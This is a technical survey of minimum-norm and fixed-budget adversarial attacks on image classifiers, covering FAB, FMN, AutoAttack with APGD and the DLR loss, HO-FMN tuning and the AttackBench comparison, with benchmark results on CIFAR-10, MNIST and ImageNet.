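Croce and Hein count three passes per iteration of FAB, two forward and one backward. But the attack, like DeepFool, needs a gradient for every class. The Torchattacks version computes these one at a time, so it makes ten backward passes per iteration on CIFAR-10. To reduce this work on datasets with many classes, Croce and Hein propose a version that projects onto the boundary with one chosen class and repeats the run for other likely classes. AutoAttack later included FAB among its attacks.

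The Torchattacks version of FAB turns the minimum-norm attack into a fixed-budget one. If the best perturbation it finds is larger than the budget, 8/255 by default, it returns the original image, so a user can't measure the size of that perturbation from the output. Restarts run only on images for which the attack has not yet found an adversarial example within the budget, so they never shorten a perturbation that already fits. The defaults are 10 iterations and a single run, whereas Croce and Hein used 100 iterations and up to 100 restarts.

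### FMN: one rule for four norms

DDN works only in ℓ2, and Brendel–Bethge and FAB have to solve a small optimisation problem at each step. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues introduced the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) as an attempt to use DDN's simple steps in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Each FMN iteration has a step for the radius ε and a step for the perturbation δ.

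The radius step depends on what has happened so far in the run. Let L be the logit of the original class minus the largest other logit, so L is negative when the attack succeeds.

- If the attack has found no adversarial example yet, the radius becomes ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖∇L‖_q, the current size plus DeepFool's estimate of the remaining distance.
- If it has found one before but the current image does not fool the classifier, ε grows by the factor 1 + γ.
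- If the current image does fool the classifier, ε shrinks by the factor 1 − γ, or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

The perturbation step scales the gradient of L to an ℓ2 length of 1 and moves δ a distance α in the direction that lowers L fastest. It then projects δ back to size ε if it is larger than ε, and clips the pixels. Both γ and α decay along a cosine curve, γ to 0.0001 and α to 0.00001, so the oscillation around the boundary dies out. In DDN, γ stays at 0.05 throughout.

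In the ellipse example, starting from (2, 2), the ℓ2 version of FMN with α = 1 computes radii of 0.970, 1.362 and 1.434, and the third crosses the boundary. DDN starts at a radius of 1 and grows it by 5% at a time, so it can't succeed before its eighth iteration, when the radius reaches 1.477. FMN needs no starting radius because it computes one from the classifier. Its formula doesn't cover ℓ0, which is not a true norm and has no matching q.

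Only the projection differs between the four norms. Suppose the perturbation after a gradient step is (0.5, −0.3, 0.1):

| Norm | Radius | After projection | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 | (0.2, −0.2, 0.1) | cut every entry off at ±0.2 |
| ℓ2 | 0.3 | (0.254, −0.152, 0.051) | shorten the whole perturbation |
| ℓ1 | 0.4 | (0.3, −0.1, 0) | bring every entry 0.2 closer to zero, stopping at zero |
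| ℓ0 | 1 | (0.5, 0, 0) | keep only the largest entry |

FMN leaves a perturbation unchanged if it is already smaller than ε, whereas DDN would stretch it to exactly ε. Pintor and colleagues found this stretching harmful in norms other than ℓ2, especially the sparse ones, because it keeps the attack from exploring nearby points. FMN can also start from an image of another class, after a 10-step binary search like Brendel–Bethge's.

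Pintor and colleagues tested FMN on four MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 images for each network and giving every attack at least 1,000 forward passes per run. They first chose the best of 10 to 16 runs for each image. With this tuning, FMN's largest gains were in ℓ1. On the CIFAR-10 network from Madry and colleagues, its median ℓ1 distance was 3.04, against 3.75 for Brendel–Bethge and 4.79 for FAB. The median ℓ2 distances were 0.61, 0.63 and 0.66, in the same order, and the three attacks were practically equal in ℓ∞. DDN did better than FMN in ℓ2 on one defended MNIST network, with a median distance of 0.79 against 0.94. Pintor and colleagues suspect that the cause was noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images.

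FMN often converged quickly. In ℓ1 on the same CIFAR-10 network, it needed 48 queries to come within 10% of its final distance, while FAB needed 124 and Brendel–Bethge 674. In ℓ2, DDN was faster, with 13 queries against FMN's 28. A query took about 25 milliseconds for FMN and 84 for FAB, again because FAB computes gradients for all the classes.

The FMN paper also compares the attack with PGD on two ImageNet networks, after tuning both attacks on 20 images. The comparison uses one small perturbation budget per norm, which FMN was not given in advance. FMN fooled ResNet-18 on 38.4% of images in ℓ1, 65.8% in ℓ2 and 55.2% in ℓ∞, compared with 31.4%, 61.7% and 51.0% for PGD. On VGG16, the two attacks tied in ℓ∞.

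Foolbox now includes both FMN and Brendel–Bethge in all four norms.

### One network under successive attacks

Three of the papers measured the ℓ2 robustness of the MNIST network from Madry and colleagues. The median distances they found differ widely:

| Measured by | Carlini–Wagner | DDN | FAB | Brendel–Bethge | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rony and colleagues, 2018 | 2.11 | 1.90 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
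| Brendel and colleagues, 2019 | 3.24 | 1.59 | not tested | 1.15 | not tested |
| Pintor and colleagues, 2021 | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.23 |

The smallest figure, 1.15, is the best estimate, and the others overstate the network's robustness by up to a factor of 3.7. Carlini–Wagner's results got worse from paper to paper, probably in part because Rony and colleagues ran it for 10,000 steps for each value of c and Pintor and colleagues for only 250. Brendel–Bethge's result also rose from 1.15 to 1.34. Pintor and colleagues started it from random images of another class rather than the nearest one.

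The difference is even larger in robust accuracy. Rony and colleagues combined three attacks image by image and found that the network kept 67.3% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.5. FAB with 100 restarts reduced it to 12.2%, on 500 test images. Croce and Hein attribute the high figures from other attacks to gradient masking, which ℓ∞ adversarial training on MNIST can cause in the other norms.

The MNIST network that Rony and colleagues trained with DDN was much more robust. Their three attacks together gave a median distance of 2.55, and FMN found 2.50 three years later. Their comparison of the two networks at 1.5 (87.2% against 67.3%) had therefore understated the advantage of training with DDN.

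### How much tuning is left

None of the four attacks asks for a budget or a penalty weight, but all of them have other settings:

| Attack | Settings left to the user | Values in the original tests |
|---|---|---|
| DDN | iterations; starting radius; γ; first and last step size | 100 to 1,000; 1; 0.05; 1 and 0.01 |
| Brendel–Bethge | trust region; starting image; repetitions; binary search steps; iterations | 8 values; nearest image of another class; 5; up to 10; 1,000 |
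| FAB | α_max; overshoot η; backward step β; iterations; restarts; radius for random restarts | 0.05 or 0.1; 1.05 or 1.3; 0.9; 100 or 300; up to 100; chosen for each model |
| FMN | iterations; first and last γ; first and last step size; starting point | 1,000; 0.05 or 0.3, then 0.0001; 1 to 1,000, then 0.00001; the original or another image |

Brendel and colleagues say that their attacks "require virtually no hyperparameter tuning" and have a single hyperparameter, the trust region. But their description also includes a choice of starting image and a number of repetitions, and one implementation adds an overshoot, a learning rate and a momentum. The attacks could still need almost no tuning if these settings hardly affect the result.

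The attack's sensitivity to the size of its trust region was tested in ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The baseline was the best result for each image over eight trust region sizes and five repetitions. Using only one size made the results 4% worse, about the same loss as for PGD and Carlini–Wagner. The same size worked for all six models without further loss, while Carlini–Wagner's results became another 16% worse when it had to use one setting for every model. Making the trust region 100 times larger or smaller worsened the results by less than 15%, while changing Carlini–Wagner's setting by a factor of 10 worsened its results by almost 50%.

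The trust region therefore hardly needs tuning in these two norms, but the number of repetitions matters more. With one trust region and one repetition instead of five, the loss rose to between 15% and 19%, again similar to PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Running the attack only once, from a single starting point, loses much of its advantage.

Pintor and colleagues, whose team included Wieland Brendel, later supplied a harder test. Besides choosing the best run for each image, they chose one setting per attack for all the images, as most users would. The table compares the median distances on two networks from Madry and colleagues:

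| Attack | CIFAR-10, ℓ2: best run per image | CIFAR-10, ℓ2: one setting | MNIST, ℓ1: best run per image | MNIST, ℓ1: one setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 | 0.86 | not tested | not tested |
| DDN | 0.64 | 0.66 | not tested | not tested |
| Brendel–Bethge | 0.63 | 0.86 | 5.81 | 49.83 |
| FAB | 0.66 | 0.77 | 3.08 | 225.7 |
| FMN | 0.61 | 0.67 | 2.95 | 4.18 |

With a single setting, Brendel–Bethge did no better than Carlini–Wagner on the CIFAR-10 network. In ℓ1 on MNIST, its median distance was almost nine times larger than with the best run per image. FAB's median distance rose to 225.7, an average change of 0.29 to each of the 784 pixels. Part of the loss may come from having fewer starting points, because the per-image figures take the best result from several, but the effect is the same for a user who can run the attack only once.

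The claim of almost no tuning therefore holds for the trust region in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, provided the user can run the attack several times from different starting images. It fails in ℓ1 and ℓ0. In ℓ0, the median number of changed pixels on the same MNIST network rose from 8 to 152. Brendel and colleagues had not tested the settings in either norm.

DDN, which has the oldest and simplest rule of the four, lost the least on CIFAR-10. FMN came next, but its step size needs adjusting when the norm changes. FMN scales the gradient to an ℓ2 length of 1, so a step with α = 1, spread over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by only about 0.02. Pintor and colleagues therefore tried α values of 10, 100 and 1,000 for ℓ∞, and 1, 5 and 10 for the other norms. *HO-FMN* (2024) later automated the choice of FMN's settings.

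## A fixed budget without manual tuning: AutoAttack (2020)

Croce and Hein, who also developed FAB, kept ε fixed instead of searching for the smallest perturbation, and automated every other setting. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, which runs with the same settings on every model.

### Projected gradient descent and its step size

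Most evaluations at the time used projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, had made the standard fixed-budget attack. Each iteration takes a signed gradient step of size α and then applies a projection Π, which returns the image to the nearest valid point within the budget:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)))

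Mądry and colleagues set the step size α by hand. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, they took 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, they trained with 7 steps of size 2 and tested with 20. They ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

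The ellipse from the earlier sections shows how a poorly chosen step size can make PGD fail. Take the input (3, 0.1) and an ℓ∞ budget of 1.05. The first coordinate can fall to 1.95, where the prediction changes if the second coordinate is within 0.22 of zero. With 40 steps of 0.01, the first coordinate only falls to 2.6, and PGD fails. With a step size of 2.1, the first coordinate reaches 1.95 at the first iteration, but the second then jumps between −0.95 and 1.15, the two ends of its permitted range, for as long as the attack runs, so PGD fails again. With a step size of 0.26, PGD succeeds at the fourth iteration.

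Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found the same problem in real defences. They tested logit squeezing, which penalises large logits during training, and clean logit pairing, which penalises differences between the logits of different images. The table gives robust accuracy on 1,000 MNIST images at ε = 0.3:

| Training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 200 steps of 0.2 | The same with 10,000 random restarts |
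|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Against PGD with its default settings, logit squeezing looks like a respectable defence that needs no adversarial examples in training. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local maxima, where an attack with small steps can get stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to an adversarial example. They recommended a grid search over PGD's settings with many restarts, which takes a lot of computation. A full run of 10,000 restarts with 200 steps each takes 4 million queries per image.

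### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein replaced the grid search with a rule that changes the step size during the run. Their attack, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole permitted range, and halves it when progress stalls. The long early steps explore the region, and the shorter later ones refine the best point found.

APGD considers halving only at fixed checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints are at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

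- Fewer than 75% of the updates since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles. If the loss rises three times and then falls back to where it started, 75% of the updates are increases, but the attack has made no progress.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the point with the highest loss so far. It also uses momentum, so each update combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous movement. If APGD halves the step at every checkpoint, a run of 100 iterations at 8/255 starts with a step of 16/255 and ends with one of 0.125/255.

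On the ellipse, APGD starts with the step of 2.1 that made PGD fail. Momentum narrows the swings of the second coordinate, but it still misses the band around zero. Only 12 of the first 22 updates raise the loss, so APGD halves the step to 1.05, which is still too long. At iteration 41 it halves the step again to 0.525, and the next update lands on (1.95, 0.03), where the score is −0.19, so the attack succeeds.

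Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using three step sizes for PGD, with and without momentum. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 models. Its average advantage was small. The best single PGD setting left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% and APGD left 54.00%. The differences on individual CIFAR-10 models were much larger, as these results at 8/255 show (PGD without momentum):

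| Defence | PGD, step ε/10 | PGD, step ε/4 | PGD, step 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 44.6% |
| A cheaper form of adversarial training | 44.5% | 45.6% | 48.8% | 43.3% |
| Restricting the network's hidden space | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Feature scattering | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% | 62.0% |

No single step size works best on all four models. On the feature-scattering model, APGD did worse than PGD with an extreme step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences distort the loss so badly that PGD with very long steps acts as a kind of random search. They reduced this model's accuracy much further by changing the loss.

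### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

A better step size cannot help if the gradient is zero. On one defended CIFAR-10 network with 81.3% accuracy on unperturbed images, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 78.94% at every step size, and so did APGD. The gradient had vanished because the softmax was saturated, and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work. With Carlini and Wagner's logit difference as the loss, PGD reduced accuracy to about 40%.

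The logit difference avoids the softmax, but it still grows and shrinks with the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divided it by another logit difference. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. With logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 and the first class correct, the loss is −1.0/1.9 = −0.53. Multiplying all three logits by 100 gives −100/190, the same number. Adding a constant to every logit also changes nothing, since the constant cancels in both differences. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive once it is wrong.

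The denominator uses the third-highest logit because, with the second-highest, the fraction would equal exactly 1 for every correctly classified image and the loss would have no gradient. The loss therefore needs at least three classes. The targeted version, which aims for a chosen wrong class, replaces z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits, so it needs at least four.

Across all the attack versions compared, the DLR loss was at most 5 percentage points worse than the logit difference on any model, while the logit difference was up to 21 points worse than DLR.

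### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs these attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

| Attack | Settings | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 1 run of 100 iterations | The strongest of the four on randomised defences |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 100 iterations for each of 9 wrong classes | Works when the softmax saturates |
| Targeted FAB | 100 iterations for each of 9 wrong classes | Looks for the smallest perturbation, using gradients of the logits |
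| Square Attack | 5,000 queries | Changes square patches at random and needs no gradients |

The targeted versions aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. On one CIFAR-10 model, untargeted DLR left robust accuracy at 48.4%, while targeting each wrong class in turn lowered it to 35.9%.

AutoAttack uses nearly 10,000 queries on an image that withstands all four attacks, about half of them for Square Attack. Broken images need far fewer, because in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break.

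### The re-evaluation of published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8 models. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the reported one, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

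The table shows seven of the models. The first six are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 or 0.031, and the last is for MNIST at 0.3.

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |
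| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Restricting the hidden space | 32.3% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 33.9% | 0.3% |
| A replacement for the softmax loss | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0% | 0% | 35.8% | 0% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Kernelised manifold mapping, MNIST | 64.3% | 30.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The robust accuracy of two networks that relied on ensemble diversity also fell, from 34.0% to 1.0% and from 30.4% to 0% at a budget of 0.02. APGD with the cross-entropy loss alone would have given the softmax replacement a robust accuracy of 89.5%, and FAB alone broke none of the images that the k-Winners-Take-All model had classified correctly. In the main comparison, targeted DLR was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model.

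Under AutoAttack, several defences presented as the best available turned out to be much weaker than the 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues. The most robust defences were all variants of adversarial training.

For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 passes and dropped FAB, because its examples lie too close to the decision boundary to stay misclassified under the randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than 10 points in seven of them.

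### RobustBench and the 8/255 convention

Croce, Hein and six co-authors then used AutoAttack to build RobustBench, which fixes the budgets in advance. They took these budgets from the literature, assuming that perturbations of that size should not change the true label. For CIFAR-10 in ℓ∞, the literature had already largely settled on 8/255. Mądry and colleagues had trained with that budget, and 25 of the 31 CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ∞ part of the AutoAttack study used it.

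The ranking then reinforced the convention, because a defence needs a result at 8/255 to appear next to the others. Croce and colleagues listed 63 CIFAR-10 models in ℓ∞ and 18 in ℓ2, and Bunzel counted 98 and 20 in 2026. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 robustness papers at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one budget. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, a 2026 paper on a new defence, still uses 8/255 by default and runs AutoAttack alongside PGD with a hand-set step of ε/10.

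RobustBench accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, give the same answer every time and do not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Croce and colleagues exclude the rest because no standard attack evaluates them reliably. Even among accepted models, AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. It measured a robust accuracy of 18.5% for k-Winners-Take-All, but Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced this to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, because such a drop is a symptom of masked gradients.

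### The case for a fixed budget, and for distances

A fixed budget makes a defence's claim precise. Mądry and colleagues first define the set of allowed perturbations, then train the network to minimise the worst loss within it. If that worst loss is small enough for every input, no permitted attack can succeed. A counterexample refutes this claim only if its perturbation lies inside the set. A list of distances does not define such a claim until someone specifies which distances matter.

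A fixed budget also matches how adversarial training works. The training uses examples within a chosen ε and doesn't reward robustness beyond it. The MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, for example, loses accuracy sharply once perturbations slightly exceed its training budget of 0.3. An average distance would mix its robustness within that budget with its robustness to larger perturbations, which it wasn't trained to resist. Very large distances also mean little, because an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey.

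A fixed-budget attack can also stop working on an image once the network misclassifies it. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy leaves only 44.8% of the test images for AutoAttack's other three attacks. A minimum-norm attack keeps working on misclassified images to try to shorten their perturbations.

This saving applies to only one budget. Croce and Hein had promoted FAB as a way to cover every budget in a single run. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that accuracy at a few chosen budgets may not fully reflect a model's behaviour.

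The threat model and training both give good reasons to report accuracy at the training budget, but a list of distances already includes that figure. The list also shows what happens just beyond the budget, where a real attacker is free to go. For example, the sharp drop after 0.3 on MNIST is useful to know about that network, and a single result at 0.3 doesn't show it.

The distances have to be accurate near the budget. On most of the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, FAB alone came within about a percentage point of AutoAttack at 8/255, but on k-Winners-Take-All it was off by 61 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2026 paper on robust classifiers, leaves FAB out of AutoAttack because it was much less effective than the other attacks on the models the paper tested. A user who wants distances therefore needs several minimum-norm attacks, just as AutoAttack combines four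 attacks.

"Parameter-free" has a narrower meaning here than for a minimum-norm attack. Croce and Hein fixed the checkpoints, the 75% threshold, the momentum, the number of iterations and the number of target classes for all models, and showed that these values work well on a wide range of models. The user still supplies the norm and ε, and APGD derives its step size from ε. Croce and Hein had to list the CIFAR-10 models in separate groups for budgets of 8/255, 0.031, 4/255 and 0.02, because robust accuracies at different budgets cannot be compared.

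## Tuning the tuners: HO-FMN, AttackBench and attack ensembles (2023–2026)

DDN, FMN and the other attacks that adjust their own perturbation size still need a loss, a step size and a number of iterations, and many users run them with the defaults. In 2023 a group at the University of Cagliari, which included two of FMN's developers, began to search for these settings automatically. With colleagues elsewhere, the group then measured how much an attack's results depend on its code and query limit, and by 2026 it was dividing a fixed number of queries among several attacks.

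### The parts of FMN that can change

Each FMN iteration adjusts the radius ε and then moves the perturbation. The second step originally had three fixed parts: the logit difference as the loss, plain gradient descent as the optimiser, and a step size that shrinks along a cosine curve. Floris, Mura and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*, made all three selectable. The fuller version of 2024, *HO-FMN*, offers these choices:

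- The loss can be the logit difference, the cross-entropy or AutoAttack's DLR loss.
- The optimiser can be gradient descent with momentum, Adam, or AdaMax, a variant of Adam.
- The step size can follow the cosine curve or fall only when an image's loss has stopped improving for a few iterations.

Adam and AdaMax scale their own steps, so they run without a schedule. That leaves 12 combinations, six with gradient descent and six with Adam or AdaMax.

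The new version also makes two smaller changes. For ℓ∞, it uses the sign of the gradient, as FGSM does, so a step size of 0.05 moves every pixel by 0.05 and FMN no longer needs very large step sizes. The group dropped the initial estimate of the distance to the boundary, because computing it requires the gradient of the logit difference, which would take an extra backward pass with any other loss. In their preliminary tests, the estimate sped up the first iterations but hardly changed the final distance.

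### How the search chooses settings for a model

Each combination has its own settings, such as the initial step size (between 8/255 and 10) and the momentum (between 0 and 0.9). Trying every value on a grid would take too long, so HO-FMN uses Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and uses it to choose which settings to try next.

For each combination, the search runs FMN 32 times. The first eight runs use settings spread evenly over the allowed ranges, and the search records the median perturbation size of each. It then fits a Gaussian process, which predicts the median for untried settings and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The next run uses the settings with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far. For example, suppose the best median is 0.049, and the model predicts 0.050 ± 0.001 for one candidate and 0.052 ± 0.010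 for another. The search tries the second, even though its predicted median is worse, because its larger uncertainty gives it an expected improvement of about 0.0027, against 0.0001 for the first. The search chooses the settings for all 24 remaining runs this way, refitting the model after each one.

The group tuned the attack on 4,096 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images, ranked the 12 combinations by their median, and ran the best ones on 1,000 other images. Every new model requires repeating the procedure.

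### Results on 12 robust models

The experiments cover only ℓ∞ attacks on 12 RobustBench models, nine for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet. The table gives the average robust accuracy at the standard budgets. The HO-FMN row uses the search's top-ranked combination for each model.

| Attack | Nine CIFAR-10 models, 8/255 | Three ImageNet models, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FMN, default settings | 68.1% | 61.7% |
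| APGD, cross-entropy | 67.2% | 60.2% |
| APGD, DLR | 65.8% | 61.1% |
| HO-FMN | 65.5% | 59.5% |

Tuning lowered robust accuracy on every model by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points compared with default FMN. The advantage over APGD is less clear. The group counts HO-FMN as better on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models, but that count uses whichever of its three highest-ranked combinations did best on the test images. With only the first-ranked combination, HO-FMN beats the better APGD version on four models, ties on one and loses on four. One reason may be that the search minimises the median distance, which was around 0.05 on these models, while the comparison is at 8/255, or 0.031, where different settings may work best.

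They left the full AutoAttack out of this comparison because comparing four attacks with one would have been unfair. Floris and colleagues had earlier listed RobustBench's AutoAttack figures for the same nine CIFAR-10 models, which average 64%. AutoAttack's figures are lower than those for HO-FMN's first choice on all nine models, by about one percentage point on average. The two sets of figures don't come from the same images, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, nothing suggests that one tuned attack can replace the ensemble at a single budget.

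### What the tuning showed about defaults

A minimum-norm attack can do very badly with the wrong loss. In 2023, Floris and colleagues tuned 16 combinations of loss, optimiser and schedule on a small set of CIFAR-10 images. With Adam and the schedule that reacts to plateaus, the average robust accuracy of the nine models was 64% using the logit difference and 96% using cross-entropy. It was at least 83% with every other combination that used cross-entropy. With 100 images the standard error is about five points, so chance can't explain a gap of 32 points. A user who had picked cross-entropy would have concluded that these models were almost immune, even after tuning the step size.

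The gap had mostly closed in the 2024 version, where cross-entropy reached the top three for two of the nine models. DLR was the best loss in that version. Gradient descent with DLR and the cosine schedule was among the top three combinations on all nine CIFAR-10 models and came first on six. Its best initial step size varied almost tenfold, from 0.031 to 0.299. But for each CIFAR-10 model, the median distances of the three best combinations were within 3% of one another, so the choice of optimiser makes little difference on CIFAR-10 once the loss and step size are reasonable. On one ImageNet model, however, the third-best combination had a median distance 26% larger than the best.

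The claim of "no tuning needed" is therefore false for FMN in ℓ∞, where the defaults overstated robust accuracy by two to four points on every model tested. *HO-FMN* describes its results as coming "without requiring any additional tuning", which is true only in the sense that a program does the tuning. Somebody still chose the 12 combinations, the 32 runs and the ranges. For two CIFAR-10 models the best step size was 8/255, the smallest allowed, and for one ImageNet model the step size, the momentum and a third setting all ended at their upper limits, so better values may lie outside the ranges.

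The tuning also takes time. One run of FMN with 200 iterations on 128 images took 7.5 seconds, and the 32 runs for one combination took 263 seconds, including 23 seconds for the statistical model. All 12 combinations would take about 53 minutes for each model. Once tuned, the attack processed 128 images on one network in about 5 seconds and found a median distance of 0.053, while APGD with a five-step binary search over ε took 18 to 20 seconds and found 0.054. The binary search had a resolution of 1/255, or 0.004, so the difference between the medians is not meaningful. The tuned attack saves about 14 seconds per 128 images, so a user would have to attack roughly 28,000 images to recover the tuning time, nearly three times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. A user who tunes only the combination that usually wins would need about 2,400.

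### An equal number of queries for every attack

While HO-FMN improved one attack, *AttackBench*, the 2024 benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compared attacks to find which to use. Papers that introduce a new attack usually report that it beats the older ones, but each paper uses different models, implementations and amounts of computation. Giving every attack the same number of iterations would not make the comparison fair either, because FMN makes one forward and one backward pass per iteration, while other attacks restart, compute a gradient for every class or run an inner search.

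Cinà and colleagues therefore limited each attack by queries, allowing 2,000 per image. They enforced the limit by wrapping the model in code that counts every forward and backward pass without changing the attack. When an image has used up its queries, the wrapper returns the correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but can't make progress. The wrapper also stores the closest adversarial example the attack produced at any point, which prevents silent success, where an attack finds an adversarial example but doesn't return it.

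To get distances from fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark searches over ε. It starts at ε = 1/255 in ℓ∞ or 1 in ℓ2, then doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one ε where the attack fails and one where it succeeds. It then does a binary search between them. The search's ten runs share the 2,000 queries, so PGD gets about 100 iterations at each ε. The benchmark also limits Carlini–Wagner to 2,000 queries, so its ranking applies only to a much shortened version of the attack.

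The 102 implementations covered 20 attacks and came from six libraries and the developers' own code. They ran on the full CIFAR-10 test set against five models and on 5,000 ImageNet images against four models. The attacks kept their default settings, so the benchmark ranks them as most people run them. An attack that needs tuning, such as FMN in ℓ∞, therefore scores lower than it could.

### The optimality index

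The smallest distances that any of the attacks found give the best available robustness–perturbation curve, which reaches zero at some budget ε₀. The score of an attack on this model is

optimality = (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)·ε₀ − A*)

where ρ(0) is the accuracy without an attack, A is the area under the attack's own curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* is the area under the best curve. An attack that breaks nothing before ε₀ scores zero.

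Suppose a model correctly classifies five images, whose smallest known distances are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09. Then ε₀ is 0.09. The area under the curve is the average distance, with failures and anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀, so A* is 0.04. An attack that finds 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 and fails on the last image has an area of 0.044 and a score of (0.09 − 0.044)/(0.09 − 0.04) = 92%. An attack that finds the smallest distance for every image except the first, where it fails, has an area of 0.056 and a score of 68%.

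The index avoids the problems that failed images cause in a plain average, but it depends heavily on the most robust image. If the smallest known distance for the fifth image were 0.5 instead of 0.09, the first attack would score 99% instead of 92% with the same results on the other four images. High scores are therefore easier to get on a model with a few very robust images, and two attacks that score one point apart can find considerably different distances. The main score averages the index over all models for one dataset and norm.

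### The leaders in each norm

The table gives the two best attacks on CIFAR-10, with their average optimality, and the best one on ImageNet.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Second on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero (98.4%) | FMN (85.3%) | σ-zero |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD (93.2%) | APGD for ℓ1 (90.9%) | APGD for ℓ1 |
| ℓ2 | DDN (92.9%) | APGD (92.9%) | DDN |
| ℓ∞ | APGD, targeted (97.6%) | APGD (97.5%) | APGD, targeted |

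σ-zero is a minimum-norm attack built for ℓ0. PDPGD, from 2021, resembles Carlini–Wagner in that it weighs distance against misclassification, but it updates the weight during the run instead of searching for it in an outer loop. The success of APGD is more surprising, because Croce and Hein designed it for one fixed ε. Combined with the search over ε, it did better in ℓ∞ than every attack designed to find minimum perturbations. The search makes it slower, though. In ℓ1 on ImageNet, APGD took about three times as long as PDPGD for a score of 98% against 97.3%.

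Members of the AttackBench team had also developed the attacks σ-zero, DDN and FMN, and AdvLib, the library with the best-performing implementations of several attacks. Testing all attacks under the same rules and publishing the code reduce the risk of bias, and attacks by other researchers performed best in ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

An average over five models can also hide how much attack rankings change from one model to another. In ℓ2, ALMA came first on the undefended network (tied at 98.9%) and on the strongest adversarially trained one (98.4%), but it scored 62.5% and 37.6% on two others and missed the top five. FAB scored about 97% on the undefended network and about 1% on the k-Winners-Take-All model, whose gradients are masked.

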